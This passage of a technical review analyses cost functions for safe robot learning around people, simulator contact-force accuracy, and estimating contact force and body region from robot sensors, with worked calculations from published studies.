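Published learning methods mostly use simpler costs. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), a method for mobile robots with arms, covers the robot with virtual spheres. It applies a quadratic penalty when a sphere enters a buffer zone around an obstacle and a large penalty for a collision. It averages these penalties over the whole robot, which would be a poor choice near people. If there were 50 spheres, a single sphere touching a face would contribute only a fiftieth of its penalty to the average.

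Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, put the distance in the policy's observation instead. The policy receives 13 numbers, including the gripper's distance to the nearest obstacle and the direction away from it. A second version adds the same information for points along the arm. They trained in simulation with only stationary objects and report that a real seven-jointed Franka Research 3 arm also avoided moving objects without further training.

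In the simpler version of the reward, the only penalty at each step is the distance to the goal, which is doubled during a collision. A collision half a metre from the goal adds 0.5 to the penalty, while one two centimetres away adds only 0.02. This may be acceptable for a robot reaching past boxes, but in a palm handover the goal is at the hand, so the added penalty would almost vanish where a collision is most likely.

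Lee and colleagues built their controller around the tool. It has a Protective mode for carrying objects, in which neither the arm nor the tool may touch anything, and an Engage mode for grasping, in which the tool may make contact. The learner receives four yes/no costs, each with its own budget:

- The robot's body collides with something.
- In Protective mode, a corner of the box around the tool comes within 2.5 centimetres of an obstacle.
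- The gripper moves faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- A joint exceeds 80 per cent of its speed limit.

A yes/no collision cost normally gives no warning, so the controller also has a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future collision. For a state $s$ followed by $s'$, the critic's value is

$$V(s)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma V(s')\big]$$

If a collision is certain in $n$ steps, the value is $\gamma^n$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, for example, the value rises past 0.8 about 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds, before the collision. The controller uses a conventional method to refine the movement and reach the target precisely while the value is below 0.8, and switches to the learned policy to avoid the obstacle when the value is above it.

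The researchers then sent a simulated obstacle towards the arm while the gripper moved the other way at 0.25 metres per second. In 50 trials at each speed, the arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it hit 6 per cent of those moving at 0.2 metres per second and 36 per cent of those moving at 0.4. An older method, which treats obstacles as sources of a repelling force, had collision rates of 4, 8 and 38 per cent at the same three speeds when it used a learned distance estimate. With moving obstacles, the methods differ by one trial in 50 at each speed, so the paper's description of the results as "comparable" is fairer than its abstract's claim to outperform the older method.

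When the older method received the obstacle's exact position and shape, its collision rate at 0.4 metres per second fell to 18 per cent. In this test, better perception helped more than replacing the older method with a learned policy. The speed of 0.4 metres per second is only a quarter of the walking speed in the protective-distance formula.

### A robot that stops or hovers

The excess-speed formula assigns zero cost to standing still, so a learner with a strict cost budget and a weak task reward may stop moving. If only the separation rule applies, the learner has to stop before reaching the palm anyway. In the earlier example, the permitted speed reaches zero at a gap of 0.26 metres.

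Repeated pauses delay a task even when the robot can eventually finish it. *Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC* models robots that pause whenever the probability of a collision passes a threshold. The length of each pause depends on the person's movements, so nobody can predict the total delay when assigning the task. Any evaluation of a policy should therefore report its completion rate and completion time alongside its cost.

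A cautious policy is not necessarily safe either. Lee and colleagues trained a policy from scratch, without first training the perception network, and found it overly conservative. In Protective mode, it completed 10 per cent of its episodes and had body collisions in 2.5 per cent, while the full system completed 67 per cent and had body collisions in 0.42 per cent. Both systems used the same costs, so the poor result came from how the policy learned to perceive its surroundings.

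The conflict is more direct in the handover, because Mulkana and colleagues penalise the distance between robot and hand, whereas a distance cost penalises closeness. Suppose a designer adds a cost on the shortfall and the gripper approaches very slowly. If the penalty per metre of shortfall exceeds the reward per metre of progress, and the bonus for grasping is too small to compensate, the gripper hovers 26 centimetres from the hand. If the penalty is smaller than the reward, the distance cost no longer keeps the gripper away from the hand at all.

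Applying different rules to different pairs of robot parts and body regions can resolve this, but changing the weights cannot. The gripper may approach the receiving hand at the combined speed, while the separation rule still applies to the elbow and to the person's face. The Engage mode is a coarser solution because it lets the tool touch anything within reach, including a person. It also depends on switching at the right moment. In the pick-and-place demonstration, the switch happened when the software had found a suitable grasp.

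### Direction and unexpected speed

A cost that depends only on distance treats a robot backing away from a person the same as one moving closer. The directed speed in $c_{\text{pre}}$ corrects this, and Lucci and colleagues also let the robot retreat at any speed. But a robot moving away from one of the person's hands may be moving toward the other. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* notes that engineers generally compute the protective distance separately for every pair of moving parts, although its own system treats the person as a single rigid body.

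A cost on directed speed permits any sideways speed, because a gripper passing 30 centimetres to the side of a hand has no speed towards it. If the person then reaches into the gripper's path at 2 metres per second, the hand arrives in 0.15 seconds, before the robot in the first example has had time to slow noticeably. An overall speed cap near people, like the 0.5 metres per second that Lee and colleagues use, limits the damage whatever direction the robot is moving in.

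The policy also needs information about the person's motion. The 13 numbers that Ikeshima and colleagues provide include the gripper's velocity but not the obstacle's, so the policy can't distinguish an approaching hand from a departing one at the same distance. Adding the rate at which the gap changes would fix this. Training with moving people also helps. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes two earlier systems that did this, one with an avatar animated from camera data and one with a hand on random paths. Neither system could detect changes in its surroundings during operation and resume training.

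The assumed speed of the person is the hardest input to defend. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the standard values of 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm, and notes that a walking robot adds its own speed to the person's. In the first example, a reach at 2.0 metres per second would raise the protective distance from 0.87 to 1.03 metres. If the robot had kept only 0.87 metres and its position data were exact, it would still be moving at about 0.05 metres per second on contact, so underestimating the person's speed would do little harm.

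The combined rule has a much smaller margin for error, because Lucci and colleagues assume that the person is still or moving slowly. At a gap of 0.3 metres, their example robot may approach a clamped upper arm at 0.83 metres per second. If the arm is free and moves towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they meet after 0.13 seconds, even if the robot brakes at once. The robot is still moving at 0.62 metres per second, so the relative speed is 2.2 metres per second. The two-mass formula predicts a force of about 600 newtons, twice the transient limit. The researchers suggest treating everywhere the person could move while the robot stops as occupied. Reachability-based safety filters use the same idea, and both approaches depend on the top speed the designer assumes for the person.

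## Getting usable contact forces from a simulator

The costs described so far need a force at every step. During training, that force usually comes from a physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move and collide. Physics engines reproduce motion fairly well, but the peak force they calculate for an impact can depend more on numerical settings than on the properties of human tissue.

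### How physics engines compute contact

An engine advances time in short steps. At each step it finds the objects that touch or overlap, calculates the forces that keep them apart, and updates their speeds and positions. Most robotics engines treat objects as approximately rigid, as Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, explain. A rigid contact has to satisfy three conditions:

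$$g\ge 0,\qquad f\ge 0,\qquad g\,f=0$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the objects and $f$ is the force pushing them apart. The last condition means that a force can act only when the gap is closed. Because rigid objects cannot deform, the engine applies whatever force stops them from approaching each other within the time step.

Mulkana and colleagues used PyBullet, a Python interface to the Bullet engine, for the palm handover. Bullet solves the conditions one contact at a time and repeats this up to a fixed number of times. If overlap remains, a spring-and-damper correction pushes the objects apart. PhysX, the engine behind NVIDIA's Isaac simulators, has a contact model from the same family but solves it differently, according to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

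MuJoCo deliberately relaxes the third condition, so a force can act while the objects overlap slightly or move apart. Its solver steers each contact towards a reference acceleration. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, the documentation of an engine that follows MuJoCo's convention, gives the formula:

$$a_{\text{ref}}=-b\,\dot\phi-k\,\phi$$

The overlap is $\phi$, and the user sets the stiffness $k$ and damping $b$ through a time constant and a damping ratio. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation argues that soft contact is more realistic because all physical materials deform, and that adjustable parameters make it easier to fit a model to a real system. Both points are fair, but the contact behaves like skin only if someone has fitted those parameters to skin.

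### One impact at different step lengths

Suppose a 1-kilogram gripper hits a clamped hand at 0.25 metres per second, and a rigid engine stops it in a single step of length $\Delta t$. The engine then reports

$$F=\frac{m\,v}{\Delta t}$$

The table compares this force with the peak force from the two-mass model's tissue spring, which has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The last column gives the impact speed at which the reported force reaches the 140-newton limit.

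| Contact model | Force at 0.25 m/s (N) | Speed at 140 N (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid, 60 steps per second | 15 | 2.33 |
| Rigid, 240 steps per second | 60 | 0.58 |
| Rigid, 1,000 steps per second | 250 | 0.14 |
| Tissue spring | 68 | 0.51 |

A cost with a fixed threshold of 140 newtons would therefore lead the robot to learn different behaviour at each step length. At 60 steps a second, the robot could hit the hand at 2.3 metres per second without incurring a cost, although the tissue spring predicts about 640 newtons. At 1,000 steps a second, it would incur a cost at 0.15 metres per second, where the spring predicts only 41 newtons.

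Shortening the time step makes the force grow without limit here, although it usually makes a simulation more accurate. At PyBullet's default of 240 steps per second, the simulated force for this gripper is close to the tissue spring's force only by coincidence. The two agree when the number of steps per second equals $\sqrt{k/m}$, which is 274 for this gripper and 116 for the Panda arm, whose effective mass is 5.5 kilograms. At the default setting, the simulation would give 333 newtons for the Panda at 0.25 metres per second, about twice the 161 newtons from the two-mass formula.

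Changing the time step can also make the solver work less well. *Assorted Pybullet notes to remember*, a set of notes from one project, mentions that PyBullet's guide recommends keeping 240 steps a second because the settings for solver iterations and error correction are tuned for that rate. The project still used 350 because it made deformable objects more stable.

MuJoCo's soft contacts make the force depend less on the step length, but their default stiffness is far below that of a hand. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021) puts the default at 2,000 to 2,500 newtons per metre for each kilogram. For the 1-kilogram gripper, this is 2 to 2.5 newtons per millimetre, at most a thirtieth of the standard's value for the hand. With enough damping to prevent a rebound, the peak force is about $2mv\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the stiffness per kilogram. This gives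 22 to 25 newtons instead of 68.

Defining stiffness per kilogram causes another problem. Genesis World explains that the engine scales stiffness by inertia so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. A setting that gives the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre against a 1-kilogram gripper would give it about 416 against the Panda, as if the hand became stiffer when a heavier robot touched it.

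Mulkana and colleagues give their simulation frequency as "1/60 Hz", presumably meaning 60 steps a second. If their half-kilogram plate could recoil, a gripper with the assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms hitting it at 0.8 metres per second would register about 16 newtons in the simulator. Modelling the same contact as a tissue spring would give 125 newtons. Impact alone probably does not explain their simulated forces, since the policy rewarded only for reaching exceeded 50 newtons in 52 per cent of attempts. The arm's motors may have added to the force. Still, their simulated violation rate of 0.2 per cent is weak evidence of how often the policy that achieved it would exceed 50 newtons on a real hand.

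### Why pressure is harder still

Calculating pressure requires a contact area, which the engines do not provide. For each contact, PyBullet returns positions on the two objects, a direction, a distance, a normal force and friction forces. MuJoCo also models contacts as points. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the contact sensor in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, gives force, duration and an average contact point.

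A 2 cm² gripper pad pressing on the palm with 100 newtons produces an average pressure of 50 N/cm². The same force through the 3 mm² screw tip produces about 3,300 N/cm². The engine can return the same force at a single point in both cases. Dividing the force by the number of contact points would not give the pressure, because that number depends on how the software represents the shapes.

A designer can estimate pressure by assigning an area to each part of the gripper and workpiece in advance, then dividing the force by the area of the part that touches. The smallest plausible area is the cautious choice. A pad that normally touches with its full face may touch with an edge if the gripper tilts, so the edge needs its own area. MuJoCo has a friction coefficient that users can interpret as the diameter of the contact patch, but they have to enter it themselves, so they can't use it to determine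 how the pressure changes during an impact.

### Simulated people

The flat plate in the palm handover is about the simplest human model possible. In the example above, the force depends on stiffness and step length as well as mass and friction, which contradicts Mulkana and colleagues' argument that the simulation can closely mimic a real hand as long as its mass and friction are accurate. A plate can give a cost function the total force on one body region, but it has no fingers for the gripper to pinch and no wrist that bends.

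Other simulators use a whole human body that replays recorded movement. Human-Robot Gym, a set of training tasks for robots working with people, mainly does this. The recordings provide realistic head and hand positions for calculating a distance cost. But the body follows its recording even when the robot hits it, so the simulation doesn't capture the difference between a free hand and a clamped one.

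A jointed body that moves when pushed makes this distinction possible, and it also shows whether the robot is bending an elbow towards its limit. Assistive Gym, a collection of simulated care tasks built on PyBullet, uses jointed human models. *RCareWorld* (2022), another simulator for care robots, bases its human models on clinical data. The models' muscle strength comes from a manual test in which an examiner subjectively grades muscle groups. Jointed limbs alone do not make the contact forces realistic, and *RCareWorld* left more realistic soft tissue to future work.

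*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds deformable tissue for a simulated bathing task. Flexible shells cover parts of a jointed skeleton. When the robot presses on a shell, the shell deforms and passes force to the bone through springs and dampers, and the joints may then move. A cost function could use the depth of the dent as well as the force and the limb's movement. However, the model may treat the fingers and head as rigid, in which case it adds little for a palm handover or for contact with the face, which has the lowest force limit.

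### Comparisons with real contacts

Direct comparisons between simulated and measured forces on a human body are scarce. One comparison, by He and colleagues, used a care-training manikin. A Franka Panda pushed on its forearm and abdomen while the researchers recorded force and indentation. They then repeated the pushes in simulation and adjusted the tissue parameters until the simulated and measured curves agreed.

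The published curves show the agreement visually but give no error in newtons. The test covered pressing on a manikin, but not impacts, human tissue, or what happens when the robot lets go. The simulated upper arm uses the forearm's parameters, which were not checked separately for the upper arm.

Another of their results shows how much a calibration error could matter. They counted a bathing attempt as safe only if the peak force stayed below a threshold of 35 per cent of a published pain limit, then repeated the calculation with other thresholds. With a scripted controller, 56.4 per cent of attempts were both successful and safe at the original threshold, 35.0 per cent at 20 per cent of the pain limit, and 71.4 per cent at 70 per cent of it. If every simulated force is wrong by the same factor, the effect is the same as moving the threshold. The share of successful and safe attempts would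 fall from 56.4 to 35.0 per cent if the real forces were 1.75 times the simulated ones, and rise to 71.4 per cent if they were half as high.

For impacts, Acosta and colleagues compared motion instead of force. They took existing data on 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table and tuned three engines to reproduce the cube's path. The average position error was 13.5 per cent of the cube's width for Drake, an engine with compliant contact, 14.9 per cent for Bullet and 25.1 per cent for MuJoCo. Contacts lasted longer and had lower peak forces in MuJoCo than in the other engines.

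Simulator rankings depend on the task. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022) cites one comparison in which PyBullet reproduced real manipulation better than MuJoCo, and another in which PhysX was better than Bullet at assembling simple objects but worse with complex ones.

More important for a contact cost, the cube's simulated path hardly changed once the stiffness exceeded a certain value. Acosta and colleagues conclude that extensive identification of contact parameters is unnecessary, which is reasonable if only the motion matters. But making a spring ten times stiffer roughly triples its peak force, so a simulator can reproduce the movement after a collision and still be badly wrong about the force.

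The palm handover does not fill this gap. Mulkana and colleagues report an average simulated force of 9.9 newtons with a standard deviation of 14.7, while most of the real handovers peaked below 3 newtons. But the real trials had a speed cap and the participants helped, so the difference cannot show how accurate the simulated forces were. When they directly checked the transfer from simulation to the real robot, they measured only position.

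### Computing impact force from speed

For impacts, a designer can ignore the engine's force and use the two-mass formula with the speed just before contact. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) did this in PyBullet for *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*. They calculated the force that each part of a UR10e arm could exert and used it to set the sensitivity of the robot's artificial skin. They chose the most sensitive setting for predicted forces of at least 280 newtons and the least sensitive for forces below 140 newtons.

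The result no longer depends on the time step, but it still depends on the stiffness and mass assumed for the person. Rustler and colleagues combined the stiffness of the hand with a mass of 5.6 kilograms for the whole arm. With these values and their speed of 0.5 metres per second, even an infinitely heavy robot would produce at most 324 newtons. With the standard's 0.6 kilograms for a free hand, the maximum would be 106 newtons.

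The engine is more useful for slow pressing, which the formula omits. Once the gripper comes to rest, the contact force balances the arm's push, whatever the step length. The force can still be wrong if the simulated motors are too strong. According to its guide, PyBullet reads each joint's maximum force from the robot's description file but does not apply it automatically. The designer has to pass it to the motor command, or the simulated robot may press harder than the real one can.

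### Calibrating and randomising the contact

Calibration means repeating measured impacts in the simulator and adjusting the stiffness and damping until the simulated forces match the measured ones. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes suitable tests, with five measurements for each combination of gripper shape and body part on a device that imitates different tissue stiffnesses. Svarny and colleagues have published data from their 2,250 impacts, including force, duration and impulse. The simulation should match the duration as well as the peak force, because a short, hard blow can have the same impulse as a longer, softer one.

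*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* had this problem with a physical pendulum. The researchers calculated a robot's impact force from how far the pendulum swung, which required them to assume a contact duration. Assuming 40 or 50 milliseconds gave low forces, and the paper treats the method as underestimating the force. Kirschner and colleagues counted a predicted force as a reasonable approximation if it was within 10 newtons of the measurement. A designer could apply the same test to a simulator.

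A calibrated simulator reproduces the measuring device's readings, not the forces on a particular person. It also needs checks in several robot arm positions, since Svarny and colleagues found that impact forces varied by more than 100 per cent across the workspace. If the engine scales stiffness by inertia, a setting fitted in one robot posture may be wrong in another.

Modelling the tissue as a light plate on an explicit spring avoids the scaling problem, because the spring's stiffness doesn't depend on what hits it. The cost function can then use the spring's compression instead of the engine's contact force. With the 1-kilogram gripper, the force peaks after 5.7 milliseconds, which allows only one or two simulation steps at 240 steps a second, and five or six at 1,000.

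When contact is modeled as a spring, shorter time steps do bring the force closer to a fixed value. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) shows the benefit of shorter steps in a simple spring-based simulator and finds that step length also causes errors in MuJoCo. Its modified version of MuJoCo shortens the steps only around a contact. When many simulations run in parallel, a collision in one does not slow down the others.

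Randomisation varies the simulated person between attempts so that the policy does not rely on one particular hand. In the example, varying the tissue stiffness from half to double its value would give forces from 48 to 97 newtons. Acosta and colleagues note that researchers rarely randomise contact parameters other than friction, and that randomisation works best when the ranges are small and the rest of the simulation is accurate. Randomisation cannot correct for a default that is thirty times too soft unless the range includes realistic values. Varying the time step instead would only expose the policy to different numerical errors.

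### Recording the peak

A cost function can miss contact forces that the simulator computes correctly. PyBullet returns only the contacts from the most recent physics step. If the physics runs at 1,000 steps a second and the policy acts 50 times a second, reading the force once per action misses 19 of every 20 values, so a force spike that lasts one step has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the cost. The published procedure for running the shielded policy of Mulkana and colleagues reads the force only when the attempt ends, so its log would not include an earlier bump against the hand.

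The simulator has to record the force at every physics step to supply the filtered peak that the cost needs. Filtering also reduces the effect of the step length. A simple 100-hertz filter would lower the one-step spike of 250 newtons from the example to about 117, and the 60-newton reading at 240 steps a second to about 56. The cost of the same impact would still vary with the step length, so a designer who changes the step length has to repeat the calibration.

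## Estimating contact force and body region from robot sensors

A simulator can report the force on each body region directly, but a real robot has to estimate it from sensors on its own body and cameras around it. Computing the cost requires the force, the contact area, the body region and whether that region can recoil, and no single sensor provides all four.

### Force at the wrist

A force sensor between the arm and the gripper gives the most direct measurement of contact force. The survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) describes the usual design, an elastic structure that bends or twists slightly under load. The sensor measures the total force on everything beyond the wrist. This includes the weight and inertia of the gripper and workpiece, which software has to subtract.

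In the palm handover, such a sensor would detect the gripper's contact with the hand. It would not detect the robot's elbow pressing into the person's shoulder, because that force reaches the robot's base without passing through the wrist. It would also not detect a finger squeezed between the jaws, because the opposing forces on the finger cancel. Detecting that contact requires sensors in the jaws or a reading from the gripper's motor.

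### Joint torques and the momentum observer

A push on one of the arm's links adds torque to the joints between that link and the base. Some arms have torque sensors in their joints, and others estimate the torque from motor current. Most of the total torque holds up and moves the arm, so the robot has to separate out the part that comes from contact.

The usual method is a momentum observer, which compares the arm's momentum with the momentum that the known torques should have produced. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) gives it in this form:

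$$\hat\tau(t)=K\Big[p(t)-p(0)-\int_0^t\big(\tau-g(q)+C(q,\dot q)^{\top}\dot q+\hat\tau\big)\,ds\Big],\qquad p=M(q)\,\dot q$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the estimated contact torque at each joint, $\tau$ the drive torque, $g$ the torque due to gravity, and $C^{\top}\dot q$ a term that depends on speed. $M$ is the inertia matrix from the effective-mass formula, and $K$ is a gain that the designer chooses. The observer needs joint positions and speeds but not accelerations, which are noisy when software derives them from speed. If the model of the arm is exact, the estimate follows the true contact torque $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ with a delay:

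$$\dot{\hat\tau}=K\,(\tau_{\text{ext}}-\hat\tau)$$

The time constant of this delay is $1/K$. Suppose it is 10 milliseconds, and the Panda arm hits a clamped hand at 0.25 metres per second. In the two-mass model, the force peaks at 161 newtons after about 14 milliseconds, but the estimate peaks at about 115 newtons, below the 140-newton limit. For a free hand, the force peaks at 50 newtons and the estimate at about 19. A higher gain $K$ shortens the delay but lets more noise into the estimate.

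*Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, explains that the first phase of an impact is too fast for a robot's control system to reduce the force. Only slowing down beforehand keeps that force within the limit. A delayed estimate therefore loses little protection in this phase, but it makes the recorded cost too low. In the slower phase that follows, control can reduce the force and the observer is more accurate. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, most real injuries arise in this later phase.

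Motor current is less reliable than a torque sensor because it also depends on friction, backlash and temperature. *FACTR 2* (2026) uses ten minutes of free movement to train a network to predict the torque an arm needs when nothing touches it, and attributes the rest to contact. When a person pushed on a Franka arm, the method's estimates differed from those of the built-in sensors by 0.55 newton metres per joint on average, compared with 1.47 for a conventional disturbance observer.

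An error of 1.47 newton metres corresponds to about 3 newtons for a contact half a metre from the joint, but about 15 newtons for one 10 centimetres away. The built-in sensors used as the reference were also imperfect, showing 0.45 newton metres on average when nothing was touching the arm. The network processed 100 readings a second, or one every 10 milliseconds, so an 8-millisecond impact on a free hand could fall between two readings.

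The method also depends on a torque constant, the factor that converts current into torque. If the constant is 10 per cent too low, a 150-newton contact is estimated as 135 newtons. *FACTR 2* considers this a minor problem for remote control and for policy inputs, which engineers rescale anyway. The error matters more for a cost function, because the contact limit is a fixed number of newtons.

### Locating the contact on the arm

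Converting joint torques into a force requires knowing where the contact is. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) does the conversion for a force at the tool:

$$\hat F=\big(J^{\top}(q)\big)^{\#}\,\hat\tau$$

The symbol $\#$ marks a generalised inverse, and $J$ describes the motion of the assumed contact point. If the real contact is elsewhere, the estimated force is wrong even when the torques are exact. For example, a force of 140 newtons at 30 centimetres from a joint produces a torque of 42 newton metres. If the robot estimates the contact point 8 centimetres too far out, it calculates a force of 111 newtons.

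*Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a simple rule to identify which link of the robot was touched, but not where on that link. Contact loads the joints between the base and the contact point but hardly affects those further out, so the last joint with a significant torque identifies the link. The rule can fail if the line of the force passes through a joint's axis, because that joint then registers no torque and the rule gives a link too close to the base.

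*UniTac* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer estimate of contact location, using a network trained on the joint angles and torques of a Franka arm. Its average error was 8.0 centimetres, and 83.5 per cent of its estimates were within 12 centimetres of the actual contact. In these tests, the arm was stationary and was touched at only one of ten trained points at a time. The estimates would probably be less accurate on a robot moving among people.

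In *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation*, Han and Kim (2026) added a force sensor under the base of a Panda arm. A base sensor registers contact on every link but measures only the combined forces. Their program keeps 100 candidate points for each contact, calculates the force at each point that would best explain the readings, and favours the candidates that fit. They tested it on recordings from 200 real trials in 20 arm postures, applying first one contact and then a second.

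| Contacts | Location error, best-fitting candidate (cm) | Force error, best-fitting candidate (N) | Location error, nearest candidate (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.62 | 2.62 | 0.36 |
| Two | 2.90 | 6.82 | 0.88 |

The errors in the last column, which the paper's abstract reports, are for the candidate closest to the true contact. A working robot could not tell which candidate that is, so a cost function should assume the larger errors. The program takes 0.69 milliseconds per update for one contact and 2.69 milliseconds for two, which adds little to the observer's own delay.

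Han and Kim trained the learned part of their program on simulated forces of 10 to 25 newtons, far below the contact limits for the hand. Two nearby contacts that push in similar directions can look like a single contact between them. In 2,000 simulated trials, about 91 per cent of the failures to count a second contact correctly involved contacts on adjacent links. When two contacts are mistaken for one, a cost function would assign the combined force to one body region, which is cautious only if that region has the lower limit.

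*Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (Grinberg and Ding, 2025) reports force errors below 0.2 newtons and location errors under a centimetre. The test arm had only two joints, so these results predict poorly how accurate the method would be on an arm with six or seven.

### Electronic skin

A sensor skin on the arm can locate contact without a model of the arm's dynamics. Rustler and colleagues covered a UR10e with eleven air-filled pads, each of which registered contact as a rise in its internal air pressure. The skin normally sends the safety controller only a yes/no signal. The researchers obtained graded readings, 30 per second, through a maintenance connection and did not use the skin's safety-rated stop. A designer who wants graded readings for a cost function should also keep the safety connection.

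They compared four ways of setting the pads' sensitivity in 720 simulated and 216 real runs, each with one collision. The first used the most sensitive setting everywhere, and the second used a medium setting on the upper arm. The other two adjusted each pad 25 times a second based on the impact force predicted from either the standard's mass estimate or the configuration-dependent one. The table shows how often the robot reacted, and the average duration of the real runs in which it responded to contact by stopping.

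| Setting | Upper arm, simulated | Upper arm, real | All parts, simulated | All parts, real | Real duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.96 |
| Fixed by robot part | 100% | 57% | 100% | 86% | 9.20 |
| Standard's mass estimate | 72% | 28% | 91% | 63% | 8.04 |
| Configuration-dependent mass | 47% | 28% | 57% | 35% | 7.28 |

The last setting shortened the real runs by 27 per cent, but the researchers added five seconds to a run's duration for every detected collision. With a shorter interruption, the saving would be smaller.

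The less sensitive settings are meant to ignore harmless contacts, so a missed reaction is not always a fault. With the configuration-dependent mass, the formula predicted average forces of 82 to 242 newtons on the robot's hand and lower arm, while the measured averages were 74 to 125 newtons. Ignoring many of those contacts was therefore reasonable. The formula leaves out the padding, which probably explains part of the difference between the predicted and measured forces.

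At the same nominal setting, the pads on the robot's upper arm reacted to every simulated contact but to only 57 per cent of the real ones. Rustler and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in sensitivity between pads. They had calibrated the thresholds on the hand and lower arm because there was no room to press the upper arm against the measuring device. A cost based on those thresholds would undercount contact with the upper arm.

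The skin can also saturate. The researchers set the least sensitive threshold at about 90 per cent of its pressure range, so it has little range left to distinguish a hard contact from a very hard one. Reactions took up to 0.29 seconds in simulation and tended to take longer on the real robot. The slow reactions mostly occurred when the predicted force was low, and those over 0.2 seconds had an average predicted force of 60 newtons.

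The robot skin in *TACTIC* (2026) covers only part of an arm and measures only the force perpendicular to its surface, so it misses rubbing. Its software checks for lost data, low batteries and disconnected boards. In *No Need to Look!* (2025), hardware faults made a skin-covered arm temporarily miss contacts. If a sensor stops sending data, the cost function should treat the force as unknown, because recording it as zero would make the robot appear safe when the sensor is broken.

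None of these sources measures the contact area. A screw tip could raise the air pressure inside a pad by the same amount as a broad surface, so the pad's air pressure does not give the pressure on a person's skin. The robot therefore needs the same preassigned contact areas as the simulator.

### Identifying the person's body region

Sensors on the robot's arm can locate a contact on the robot, but they do not show whether the robot touched a hand or a face. To identify the body region, the robot needs cameras and software that tracks the person's body. It can then convert the estimated contact point into a position in the room and look for the nearest tracked body region.

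This works poorly when two regions are close together. If a worker rests a chin on one hand, a location error of a few centimetres is enough to mistake one for the other. The robot arm may also block the camera's view at the moment of contact. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing robots under occlusion and noise, and checking that they become less cautious again once the uncertainty clears.

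Tracking delay matters more when a robot is choosing its next action than when it is calculating a cost after the attempt. During the longest camera delays that Bricher and Müller measured, a hand reaching at 2 metres per second moves 0.6 to 1.6 metres, so a robot acting on this data may misjudge which body region is in its path. When the robot calculates the cost afterwards, it can avoid most of this error by matching each force reading with the image taken at the same moment.

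The robot must also infer whether a body part is clamped. Tracking may show that a hand is lying on a workbench, but if the view is blocked, the cost function should treat the hand as clamped.

### How much margin noise requires

Suppose the force estimate has a standard error of 10 newtons, and its errors are normally distributed with an average of zero. A true force of 150 newtons on a clamped hand is over the limit, but it reads below 140 in 16 per cent of contacts. To miss at most 1 per cent of contacts that are exactly at the limit, the robot needs a lower threshold:

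$$T=F_{\lim}-2.33\,\sigma=140-23.3\approx 117\ \text{N}$$

| Standard error $\sigma$ (N) | Share of 150 N contacts that read below 140 N | Threshold for a 1% miss rate (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 133 |
| 10 | 16% | 117 |
| 20 | 31% | 93 |

The margin also causes false alarms. With a threshold of 117 newtons and a standard error of 10 newtons, about a quarter of harmless 110-newton contacts would count as breaches.

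These figures assume one reading per contact, or an error that stays the same throughout. If the error changes independently with each reading, taking the highest reading overestimates the force. For a steady contact of 125 newtons, read 25 times in half a second, the highest reading would average about 145 newtons. Averaging several readings would reduce this error, but it would not correct a wrong torque constant or a badly calibrated pad.

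Misidentifying the body region can cause a much larger error than the usual error in the force estimate. If the robot presses on a face with 130 newtons and the software labels it a hand, the load ratio is 0.93 instead of 2.0. With the correct label, the robot would have to read 130 newtons as 60 to get about the same ratio, which is off by seven standard errors. The difference is larger for a brief impact because the limit doubles for the hand but not for the face. An impact of 260 newtons would have a ratio of 0.93 on a hand and 4.0 on a face.

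A cautious cost function can allow for both kinds of error by using an upper bound on the force and the lowest limit among the plausible regions:

$$\tilde u=\max_{r:\,P(r)>\varepsilon}\;\frac{\hat F+z\,\sigma}{F_{\lim,r}}$$

$P(r)$ is the probability that the contact is on region $r$, and the designer ignores any region whose probability is below $\varepsilon$. The value of $z$ sets the margin, and $z = 2.33$ again corresponds to 1 per cent. The pressure ratio needs the same treatment.

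Suppose the robot estimates a force of 50 newtons with a standard error of 10, giving an upper bound of 73. The tracking software gives a 97 per cent probability that the contact is on the hand and 3 per cent that it is on the face. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, the face's limit applies because the face's probability exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the load ratio is 1.13. Once the hand moves clear of the face, the ratio for the same reading falls to 0.52. This method avoids treating every contact as a face contact, which would slow the robot about tenfold. It protects the face only if the probabilities are accurate, so the designer has to check them against labelled contacts, including partly hidden ones.

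### Learning from a biased estimate

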